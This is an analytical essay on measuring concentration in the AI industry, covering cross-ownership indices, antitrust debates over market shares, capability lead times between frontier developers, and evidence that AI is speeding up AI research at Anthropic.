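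Anthropic has also committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. These contracts probably give the two companies more influence than their shares do, because Anthropic can outvote a shareholder but needs chips to train its models.

The suppliers depend on the developers too. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. That amount is roughly equal to OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter. Amazon paid about $18 billion for a stake in Anthropic that was worth about $161 billion at the offering price. Microsoft and Amazon would each lose a great deal by crippling their partners.

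### The modified HHI

An ordinary HHI treats two companies as either fully separate or fully merged. Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI in 1986 to handle joint ventures, and Daniel O'Brien and Salop extended it in 2000 to cases where one company owns part of another.

The method builds on the Cournot model, in which a firm's extra sales also lower the price its rivals receive. A firm normally ignores its rivals' loss. But suppose firms A and B each have 20 percent of the market, and A owns 15 percent of B. If the stake is "silent", meaning that it carries a share of B's profits but no say in B's decisions, A bears 15 percent of B's loss as well as all of its own. A therefore sells a little less and charges a little more.

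A's markup now depends on its own market share plus 15 percent of B's. Averaging the markups over the whole market, as before, adds one term to the HHI:

stake × A's share × B's share = 0.15 × 20 × 20 = 60 points.

A full merger would add 2 × 20 × 20, or 800 points, because each half of the merged firm would take full account of the other's losses.

The rights attached to a stake can matter much more than its size. If A controlled B while owning only 15 percent of it, the addition to the index would be more than three times that of a merger. A dollar of B's profit would be worth 15 cents to A, while a dollar of A's own profit would be worth the full dollar. Managers who ran B purely for A's benefit would therefore value A's profit 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.67, times as highly as B's, and would readily sacrifice B's sales to help A. The addition is then (0.15 + 6.67) × 20 × 20, or about 2,730 points.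 Setting the stake to 100 percent in the same formula gives the merger's 800 points.

Google's stake in Anthropic looks close to the silent case. Under the same two guesses at Google's model revenue, the stake would add about 95 points to the three-firm revenue index at $20 billion a year and about 165 points at $50 billion. Neither increase is large enough to change the overall assessment of the market.

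The other two stakes are larger but add little to the modified HHI. Amazon and Microsoft sell models of their own, but they matter to Anthropic and OpenAI mainly as suppliers. If Microsoft's models had 1 percent of the market's revenue and OpenAI's had 33 percent, Microsoft's 27 percent stake would add about 9 points to the index. The formula covers only firms that compete with each other, so it does not account for the possibility that a supplier favours one customer over another.

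Concentration is harder to measure when one investor owns parts of two rivals, as Microsoft does. It joined Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC in buying $26 billion of nonvoting Anthropic shares at the time of the offering. The modified HHI accounts for such common ownership, but it requires an assumption about how much managers care about each shareholder's other investments. Analysts often assume that a shareholder's influence is proportional to its voting shares, but a holder of 5 percent may have no influence.

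The main dispute about the measure concerns common ownership and began with airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared fares with the modified HHI and reported in 2018 that fares on the average American route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been without overlapping shareholders such as large investment funds. O'Brien, one of the measure's inventors, and Keith Waehrer objected that such a comparison can't show causation, because the modified HHI contains market shares as well as ownership stakes, and a change in demand or costs can move both market shares and fares. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later re-examined the airline data and concluded that market shares, not ownership, produced the correlation.

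The dispute affects whether we can infer anything about how real companies behave from the 60 extra points. It doesn't change the arithmetic of a silent stake, which follows from the model's assumptions.

Apart from the issues in the airline dispute, the formula assumes that a shareholder cares about a rival's success in proportion to its stake. That is reasonable when success means profit, but less so in a takeoff. If Anthropic gained a decisive strategic advantage, Google would have no claim to 13.4 percent of the resulting power. It might not even get 13.4 percent of the profits, since anyone who controlled the world could ignore shareholders. A silent stake could make Google compete a little less hard on prices, but it gives Google little reason to accept losing a race for such an advantage.

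### An index of business ties

One could try to use data on business relationships to decide which companies belong together. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* started from 36 model providers and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs published between November 2022 and October 2026. A language model then extracted every business relationship, such as "Amazon invests in Anthropic", from more than 13,000 documents. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and found a mistake in one, though they couldn't check four others.

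The researchers calculated an HHI of 0.036 (360 on the 10,000-point scale) for relationships that involve AI models. The effective number of companies is about 28, out of 1,204. Like the study's figure for compute, this index is based on counts of relationships rather than market strength. The researchers note that weighting companies by revenue would probably give a higher figure.

They also conclude that concentration in the whole network has been rising, which is only partly right. The Gini coefficient rose, as did the share of ties held by the top tenth of organisations. But the effective number also rose, which means the HHI fell. Hirschman's old objection to inequality measures explains how. When hundreds of small companies join a network, they make it more unequal but also reduce the largest companies' share of the total. For takeoff the HHI is the better guide, because many tiny newcomers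 don't bring the leader closer to dominance.

The network is more useful for finding groups. The researchers used an algorithm that groups organisations that share many partners. It placed OpenAI with Microsoft, Oracle, AMD and the investor SoftBank. It placed Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and American federal agencies, but not with Google.

If we treat each of those groups as one actor, Microsoft and Oracle become a single owner with 22.5 percent of the world's AI compute, close behind Google's 25 percent, and the ownership index rises from 1,240 to about 1,415. The change is modest, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any chips to add to their partners' totals.

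Members of a group don't necessarily share a purpose, however. The algorithm also grouped the United States with DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. American restrictions on Chinese companies presumably account for some of those ties, since the data include regulation as well as partnerships.

### Which boundary suits a takeoff

For this purpose, an actor should be any entity that can direct its resources toward a single plan in the time a takeoff allows. By that standard, a company is usually the right unit. Anthropic's management can move chips from customers to research within days without needing Amazon's or Google's votes. In Yudkowsky's scenario, hardly anyone outside the company would have time to intervene.

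A company together with its cloud supplier is a less convincing unit, partly because developers have several suppliers. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so it isn't clear whose group it would belong to. If any large stake or rental contract joined two companies, Google's stake would join DeepMind to Anthropic, Microsoft's holdings would join both to OpenAI, and SpaceX's leases would add SpaceXAI. Four of the five developers would become a single actor with 84 percent of the compute, and the HHI would be about 7,250. That would misdescribe the market in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers.

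Suppliers also have a kind of power that a share doesn't measure. Amazon could perhaps stop Anthropic by switching off the machines it supplies, but it couldn't make Anthropic's researchers pursue Amazon's plan. This power is something like a veto, and it matters because it can prevent a local takeoff or decide which of several developers gets to attempt one. But adding Amazon's chips to Anthropic's total would treat the veto as if it were extra capacity for Anthropic.

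Countries are the hardest case. Akimitsu argues that concentration among companies is a matter for antitrust and concentration among countries a matter for statecraft. That division makes sense for policy, but a country is a single actor only to the extent that its government can direct its companies. Developers in the same country may be each other's fiercest competitors. In ordinary times, therefore, the index value of 10,000 for American compute shows only where parent companies are based.

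The longer a takeoff lasted, the more a government's power over its companies would matter, and the more weight the country index would deserve. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require companies to put government orders first. A government that felt threatened could go further and nationalise its developers, a possibility Barnett raised. Even without such steps, a government could keep its companies' best models from foreign customers, and a bloc of countries could outgrow the rest while its own companies stayed level with one another.

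A state takeover would also be a sudden change that no one could predict from trends in company shares. The compute index would jump from 2,220 to 10,000 in a day, with no new chips installed. The new actor would be far larger than any developer. A government that could direct all five American hyperscalers would start with about eight times as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

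## How competition scholars judge market shares in AI

Even after an analyst has decided which organisations to count, it isn't obvious what their shares reveal. Economists have argued about that for decades in ordinary industries, and several competition scholars have recently taken up the question for AI. (Unless the text names a source, the indices in this section are again the author's own calculations.)

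### Concentration and market power

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices well above its costs without losing too many customers. Economists in the 1950s and 1960s often inferred market power from concentration, because concentrated industries tended to earn higher profits. Three articles from 2019, which Akimitsu summarises, reject that inference. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton insist on studying each industry separately. Chad Syverson stresses that conclusions depend on how one defines and measures market power. Carl Shapiro points out that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, so the reason for the rise matters.

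Suppose ten developers each have 10 percent of a market, for an HHI of 1,000. One of them halves its costs, cuts its price and wins half of every competitor's customers. It now has 55 percent, the others have 5 percent each, and the index is 3,250. The market is now highly concentrated, but customers are better off, at least until the leader raises its price.

Shares are still useful for choosing which cases to investigate. Collecting them takes much less work than estimating costs and demand, and a false alarm does little damage if a proper investigation follows. American merger law works this way, since companies can rebut the presumption that a high HHI creates. Akimitsu adds that an index is most informative where buyers have no substitute. By that standard, ASML's score of 10,000 for the most advanced lithography machines is strong evidence of market power. ChatGPT's 53 percent of chatbot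 visits is much weaker evidence, because a visitor can open another website.

How a market is defined can even reverse the trend in measured concentration. Studies of broad US industries found that most became more concentrated after the late 1990s. Lanier Benkard and co-authors (2026) instead studied narrow product markets of the kind antitrust agencies use. According to Akimitsu, they found that the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019.

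Both findings can be true. In a hypothetical case, AI has four uses of equal size, each with its own monopolist. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 for each use and 2,500 for the four together. Two of the developers then expand into every use, split each one equally and drive out the other two. The index is now 5,000 both for each use and for the industry, so concentration has halved in every market where customers shop but doubled across the industry. For takeoff, the industry-wide figure seems more relevant, because two developers now have the business that four used to share.

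### Vipra and Korinek's natural-monopoly forecast

In September 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader, Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. Developing a frontier model has a high fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little. If development costs $10 billion and serving the whole market costs another $1 billion, one developer needs $11 billion, while two developers with equally good models need $21 billion between them to serve the same customers.

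Economies of scope add to this advantage, though Vipra and Korinek think they are smaller. One company can produce several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can produce one each. Scarce talent, data and computing power also make entry harder.

On the demand side, Vipra and Korinek expected network effects to grow as more of the economy used AI. Strong network effects can make a market "tip", meaning that a small lead attracts users, who make the product more attractive to others, until one firm has nearly all the users. They also thought moving first gave a company a large advantage, but that the company could keep it only by continuing to spend heavily on deployment, marketing and distribution.

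Even a monopoly may behave tolerably if the market is contestable, meaning that an outsider could enter and take customers from an incumbent that overcharged. A leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed in May 2023 that Google and OpenAI faced no significant barriers to entry. Vipra and Korinek disagreed with this claim for frontier models, but they expected intense competition among less advanced ones. They wanted antitrust authorities to stop the leading firms from blocking entrants through predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive competitors out), lobbying, or control of the products that other firms build on the leaders' models. They also thought governments might have to regulate the leaders somewhat like public utilities.

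Korinek and Vipra's expectation of competition among models behind the frontier has held up well, as the crowded market on OpenRouter shows. No monopoly has appeared at the frontier either. OpenAI moved first but still lost its lead in revenue and much of its share of chatbot visits. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of the same paper, shifted the emphasis and described "fierce competition among the leading players".

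One reason may be that serving customers turned out to be expensive. OpenAI used about as much compute for inference as for research and development in 2025. If serving the market in the example cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, a second developer would raise the industry's total cost from $20 billion to $30 billion, which is a considerable waste but much less than a doubling.

Three services still hold most of the chatbot market, though it hasn't tipped toward one company. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Charles River Associates, puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at over 91 percent. It rejects the idea that one platform must win, on the grounds that each of the three has a different strategy that works. In Similarweb's figures, the three largest services' combined share of visits fell only from 91 percent in May 2025 to 89 percent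 a year later, although the HHI fell from 5,960 to 3,630.

This outcome doesn't refute Vipra and Korinek, who allowed for either one leading producer or a small number. It may also be too early to judge. *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by another consultancy, Fideres, describes a typical path for digital platforms, from easy entry through intense rivalry to consolidation around one or two firms. We should see fierce competition in 2026 whether AI is heading for consolidation or will stay competitive, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

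The market power of the surviving AI developers depends on more than high development costs. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) treats the capital needed to build a competitive model and the interchangeability of models as separate questions. If models are expensive to build but interchangeable, AI resembles crude oil, with a few very large producers selling much the same thing. Frontier developers have good prospects of oligopoly profits only if models are expensive to build and stay distinctive.

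### Thomas on incomplete shares

An antitrust authority normally first decides which products customers treat as substitutes, then calculates each firm's share of sales among them and uses the shares to help judge whether a firm has market power. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026), a law professor at Tübingen, examines how far this procedure works for AI. He considers turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic. People use models in so many ways that it is difficult to find data that cover the whole market and can be expressed in a common unit.

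The first difficulty in measuring market shares is deciding whether downloading a model competes with buying access to one. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may have otherwise bought access from OpenAI, in which case the two compete. But they don't compete for that hospital's business if it would never send patient records to an outside company. Even where they do compete, nobody knows how many tokens of paid use a download should count as.

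Each of the four measures has a different leader. Anthropic leads in revenue, ChatGPT in website visits and DeepSeek in requests on OpenRouter, while the largest share of downloads belongs to an account that repackages other people's models. Adding more platforms helps only a little. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56 percent of tokens in August 2026 on another gateway, run by Vercel. But customers who connect directly to a developer bypass both gateways.

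Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise", despite maintaining a public dashboard of them. Lambert relies mainly on start-ups that host open models, because the large cloud companies don't seem to publish usage by type of model, though they probably host many open models too.

Thomas concludes that when nobody can calculate complete market shares, the three steps become a single analysis of competition. An authority then has to look directly at effects, such as whether customers would leave if a developer raised its price, using whatever partial data are relevant. Thomas calls for more empirical research, especially surveys. The card-payment study by Egan and colleagues, which estimated how strongly consumers respond to prices, takes a similar approach.

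The legal scholar Louis Kaplow took a more radical position in 2010. He argues, in a passage quoted by Stucke (2025), that no one can sensibly choose a market without first estimating market power, which is what defining the market is meant to reveal. If so, shares add nothing even with perfect data, and Kaplow wanted courts to stop defining markets. Thomas's argument is narrower and easier to accept, because it leaves shares a role in industries with good data. It fits AI well, because an analyst has to decide how much tokens or visits matter before calculating anything.

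Surveys would be less useful for studying takeoff. Customers can say whether they would drop Claude if its price rose by 10 percent, but they wouldn't know what Anthropic could do with an unreleased model.

### Aoki's dashboard

Reiko Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes several measures in place of a single index. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) identifies network effects and economies of scale at every level of the AI supply chain, from data to models. Aoki's two main concerns about how competition develops over time are that a market may stop being contestable and that established firms may deter entrants or foreclose them, for instance by denying them something they need.

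Traditional measures such as the HHI and markups describe a market at one moment, so Aoki's dashboard combines six indices. Readers can match these indices with figures from the preceding sections.

| Aoki's index | Evidence from 2025–26 (author's selection) | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Consumers are very sensitive to price | Competition |
| Entry and scaling | Among dedicated model developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have passed $1 billion in run-rate revenue | Concentration |
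| Innovation | Developers released 164 frontier models in 2025 | Competition |
| Market mobility | Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue | Competition |
| Switching | Only 20 to 45 percent of a provider's subscribers remain after a year | Competition |
| Access to strategic inputs | Five companies own 71 percent of AI compute, and TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced chip packaging | Concentration |

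The mobility index would fill a clear gap, because the two-firm revenue HHI moved little when Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

The weights are harder to choose. Aoki reasonably says that they differ across technologies and over time, but this means two analysts can reach opposite verdicts from the same dashboard. Four of the six rows above suggest a competitive market, but an analyst who cared mostly about the other two, entry and inputs, would still call it concentrated. For takeoff, entry and inputs probably deserve the most weight, and customers' willingness to switch much less, because a developer needs chips more than loyal customers to pull ahead.

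Thomas's and Aoki's articles appeared in a special issue of the *Network Law Review* prepared with the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that often argues against antitrust intervention. Neither article's main argument depends on that position. Under either argument, an authority could act against a firm with a modest share, as well as excuse one with a large share.

### CCIA's competitive market and Wheeler's bust

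The consultancy RBB Economics prepared *Generative AI* (2026) for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta. The November study finds the evidence through October consistent with effective competition, and recommends vigilance rather than broad regulation in advance. CCIA has an interest in that conclusion. In June it had opposed extending the European Union's digital-market rules to AI, in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’* (2026).

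The first finding CCIA (2026) highlights is that prices have fallen. In late 2022, customers paid about $20 for a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4. Three years later they paid roughly 40 cents, 98 percent less. But a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, a profit-maximising monopolist charges three times its cost. If the cost fell from $6.67 to 13 cents and the elasticity stayed the same, the price would fall from $20 to 40 cents without any competition. The decline is good for customers, but it can't be treated as evidence of rivalry without knowing costs.

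CCIA also reports that the top place on a coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months. But MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) reports that on Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, the gap between first and tenth place is often too small to be statistically significant. If that is also true of the coding leaderboard, some of the 13 changes were due to chance. This would support CCIA's broader point, because models that trade places by chance must be about equally good. However, this evidence covers only models that developers have submitted for ranking.

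The evidence on customers is weaker. CCIA says that 78 percent of companies use two or more model families, but in the Azure data described earlier, most firms with several models did more than 90 percent of their work with one of them. Start-ups' 63 percent share of revenue is for applications, which companies build on top of models, and the application market could thrive even with a single supplier of models.

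The most dramatic figure comes from a developer gateway, where the combined share of the three largest American developers fell from about 72 to 29 percent in the year to June 2026. That figure leaves out Chinese developers, so it is not a CR3. On OpenRouter, a similar gateway, the three largest developers of any nationality still had 65 percent of text requests in one week of October. Concentration may therefore have changed much less than the list of leading developers, which had changed a great deal.

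Sources with less at stake than CCIA support a milder version of its conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), a brief from the government-funded OECD, finds that technology giants face some competition in language models, where prices are falling and technological leadership is changing. It also finds significant risks to competition in the structure of AI markets. Demirer and colleagues also found frequent turnover among leading models. CCIA seems right that rivalry was intense up to October 2026, at least for the models that developers sell.

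Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings, 2026) that if the investment boom ended in a bust like those of the railways, dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. Companies that rely on outside investors would run out of money, and companies with profits from other businesses could buy them cheaply. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* gives a similar reason for expecting big technology companies to gain in the long run, namely that they can afford short-term losses. American merger law might not prevent such purchases, because it can allow a firm to buy a failing competitor when no less harmful buyer is available.

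In Vipra and Korinek's 2023 paper, Brookings disclosed that it received support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. Vipra also had a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Wheeler's call for regulators to restrain dominant firms and much of Vipra and Korinek's advice go against the four donors' interests, so the funding is little reason to discount either.

Wheeler's factual claims need checking. In December 2025 he said that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), but Epoch AI estimates that the three largest owners had about 55 percent at the end of that month.

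A bust might harm the dominant firms. Fortune (2026) reports that, until recently, most investors were reassured that big technology companies, unlike the railways, were paying for much of the AI boom out of their profits. But West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026. West cited a Morgan Stanley projection that big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. They would have to borrow or raise much of the rest, and a bust would make that harder.

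The largest independent developers also have some protection. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover its commitments for the next twelve months almost twice over, even with no revenue. Smaller developers look more vulnerable, though some of their work would survive a bankruptcy as downloaded weights. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could support new innovation after a crash, as other stranded assets can.

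CCIA's evidence can't refute Wheeler because it comes from years when challengers could easily raise money. The market may be competitive now and still consolidate quickly once challengers can't easily raise money.

### Where antitrust and takeoff analysis diverge

Antitrust scholars study who can raise prices or exclude rivals, while takeoff analysts study who could gain lasting power over everyone else. The two questions are connected because a firm with market power has the money and motive to seek political power, which can then protect its market position. Akimitsu attributes this argument to the economist Luigi Zingales. Some competition scholars also look beyond individual markets. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that studying one market at a time can hide how a company's control over data flows strengthens it across several.

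But the answers can differ, first in the case of the efficient leader in Shapiro's criticism. An antitrust economist is reassured to learn that a developer gained share because it has the best research. For takeoff, that is one of the more worrying explanations, because the leader might use its better research to extend its lead. A leader that owes its share to exclusive contracts or a famous brand may have no technical advantage to build on.

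A market can also satisfy every antitrust test while one developer prepares to gain a large lead. Suppose five developers sell nearly identical models at close to cost, and customers switch between them every month. One developer also has a much better model that it uses only for its own research. It hasn't raised prices or excluded rivals, so a competition authority has little reason to investigate.

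The HHI can also be high in a market where dominance would do little to help a firm take over the world. For translation on OpenRouter, for example, it approached 8,000, and a dominant translation service might well overcharge.

Even where both analyses identify the same company, antitrust enforcement may be too slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a court ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. An AI takeoff lasting weeks or months would be over before such a case reached trial.

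Remedies for market power can also conflict with remedies for safety risks. Vipra and Korinek observe that competition may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety, while developers in a concentrated industry may take more account of the risks they create. Breaking up the leading developer would reduce its market power but could intensify the race among its successors. If the leading developers agreed to postpone a dangerous training run, an antitrust authority might have to treat the agreement as possible collusion.

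## Capability thresholds and lead times

Market shares describe what developers have bought and sold. A takeoff may depend more on what their best models can do, and especially on who first passes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which an AI system can do something strategically important that weaker systems cannot. The automation of AI research is the threshold that matters most here, because a developer that passed it could speed up all its later work. (Unless the text names a source, the indices in this section, and the conversions of scores into months, are the author's own calculations.)

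### Why capability has no shares

When one developer buys a chip, the others can't use it, but when Anthropic releases a better model, OpenAI's models can still do everything they could do the day before. All developers can improve at once and pass the same threshold, so capability has no total to divide into shares.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. An HHI calculated from ECI scores is meaningless because it changes when the same number is subtracted from every score. If two developers score 174 and 169, their "shares" are 50.7 and 49.3 percent, and the HHI is 5,001. Subtracting 160 from both scores keeps the gap at five points but changes the shares to 61 and 39 percent and the HHI to about 5,240.

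Subtracting 160 is legitimate because such a scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how a mathematics index was built to be comparable with the ECI. Each AI model gets an ability, θ, and each question gets a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). If a is 1, a model answers correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and 88 percent of the time when its ability is two units higher.

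The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Setting them at 30 and 50 instead would change the "shares" calculated from the scores, even though the gaps between models would stay the same.

### Two industries with the same index

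In this example, the five developers from the first section again have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the compute. We assume that AI progresses by 14 points a year and that automating research doubles the pace for any developer that achieves it.

| Developers past the threshold | First developer's gain in a year | Gain of each of the other four | Change in the gap | HHI of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
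| Only the first | 28 points | 14 points | +14 points | 2,250 |
| All five | 28 points | 28 points | none | 2,250 |
| None | 14 points | 14 points | none | 2,250 |

The first row could show the start of a local takeoff and the second the start of a global one. In the third, no takeoff has begun. The HHI is the same in all three and will stay the same until faster progress changes who can afford the chips. The developer that passes the threshold alone could be the one with 10 percent rather than the largest.

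The example assumes that everyone agrees where the threshold is. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. Cotra calls the 25 percent "pretty arbitrary". A much lower milestone, "adequacy", requires only that AI systems make some progress with no humans. Cotra says the choice of definition can double or triple the median forecast for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

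Under the 25 percent rule, a developer that would lose 24 percent has passed and one that would lose 26 percent has not, though they are practically equal. The first two rows of the table differ importantly only because the example assumes the threshold has a large effect on speed. If automation raises speed gradually, each developer's rate of progress is more useful to know than whether it has passed the threshold.

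### How long a five-point lead lasted

Lead time, the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, describes a capability gap better than a share does. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). Epoch AI found in a September analysis that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gap is a lead of about 4.3 months.

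OpenAI took far less time to catch up. Its GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by November 17, ending a public lead of about a week. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models together at the top of the index.

The four-month figure assumed that OpenAI was still at 169 when Fable 5.2 came out and would advance from there at the usual pace. But 169 was the score of OpenAI's last released model, and the company must already have been close to finishing the next one. Dividing the gap in scores by the usual rate of improvement shows how far ahead of the trend the leader is. It predicts when the follower will catch up only if the follower has no new model in preparation, which is rarely true of a frontier developer.

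The conversion is also sensitive to its inputs. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, another Epoch AI analysis, by Lee, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points instead of 169, though Epoch AI may have recalculated the scale in between. If 166 were comparable with 174, the lead would have been eight points, or nearly seven months. The assumed pace matters just as much. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, uses a trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's recent models, on Anthropic's own version of the index. At that pace, five points take two months.

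Who leads also depends on the skill. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but it was three points behind in software engineering. These gaps put OpenAI nearly two months ahead on the whole index and Anthropic about two and a half months ahead in programming. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Programming surely matters more for automating AI research than most of the other fields do.

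A model can have the top score without having passed any particular threshold. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### The lag of open-weight models

An open-weight model's lag behind the best closed models shows how long a capability stays exclusive to the companies that sell it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated the lag from scores by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity in its October analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

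Timing may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI published its estimate on October 16, a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and almost three weeks before the weights became public. The lag grows whenever a closed developer improves its best model and drops when a good open-weight model appears, so two sound measurements taken a few weeks apart can differ by months.

The rest is probably due to subject matter, because a general index averages many skills, and an open-weight developer can be close behind on most of them while trailing badly on one. Some developers also deliberately limit their models' hacking skills. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This removal can't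 explain an estimate made before the release, but it would lengthen the lag in a later one.

### Evidence of AI speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence on the research threshold concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

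METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

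The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

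The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters. In April, Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had accelerated on three of four measures. Those three are weighted toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools. AI research includes a lot of checkable programming, but it also involves decisions about what to try, which no benchmark can mark right or wrong within minutes.

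Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. A model's capability comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
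2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, output is the square root of labour times compute.
3. With compute unchanged, doubling that output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold.

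Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about twelvefold. However, the calculation depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, the third step would give about 3 to 5 times the labour instead of 4 to 9.

According to Cotra, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the effect of AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models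 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated research fully.

Anthropic first warned in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a November 10 amendment, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and specifically not on what it had observed from current models.

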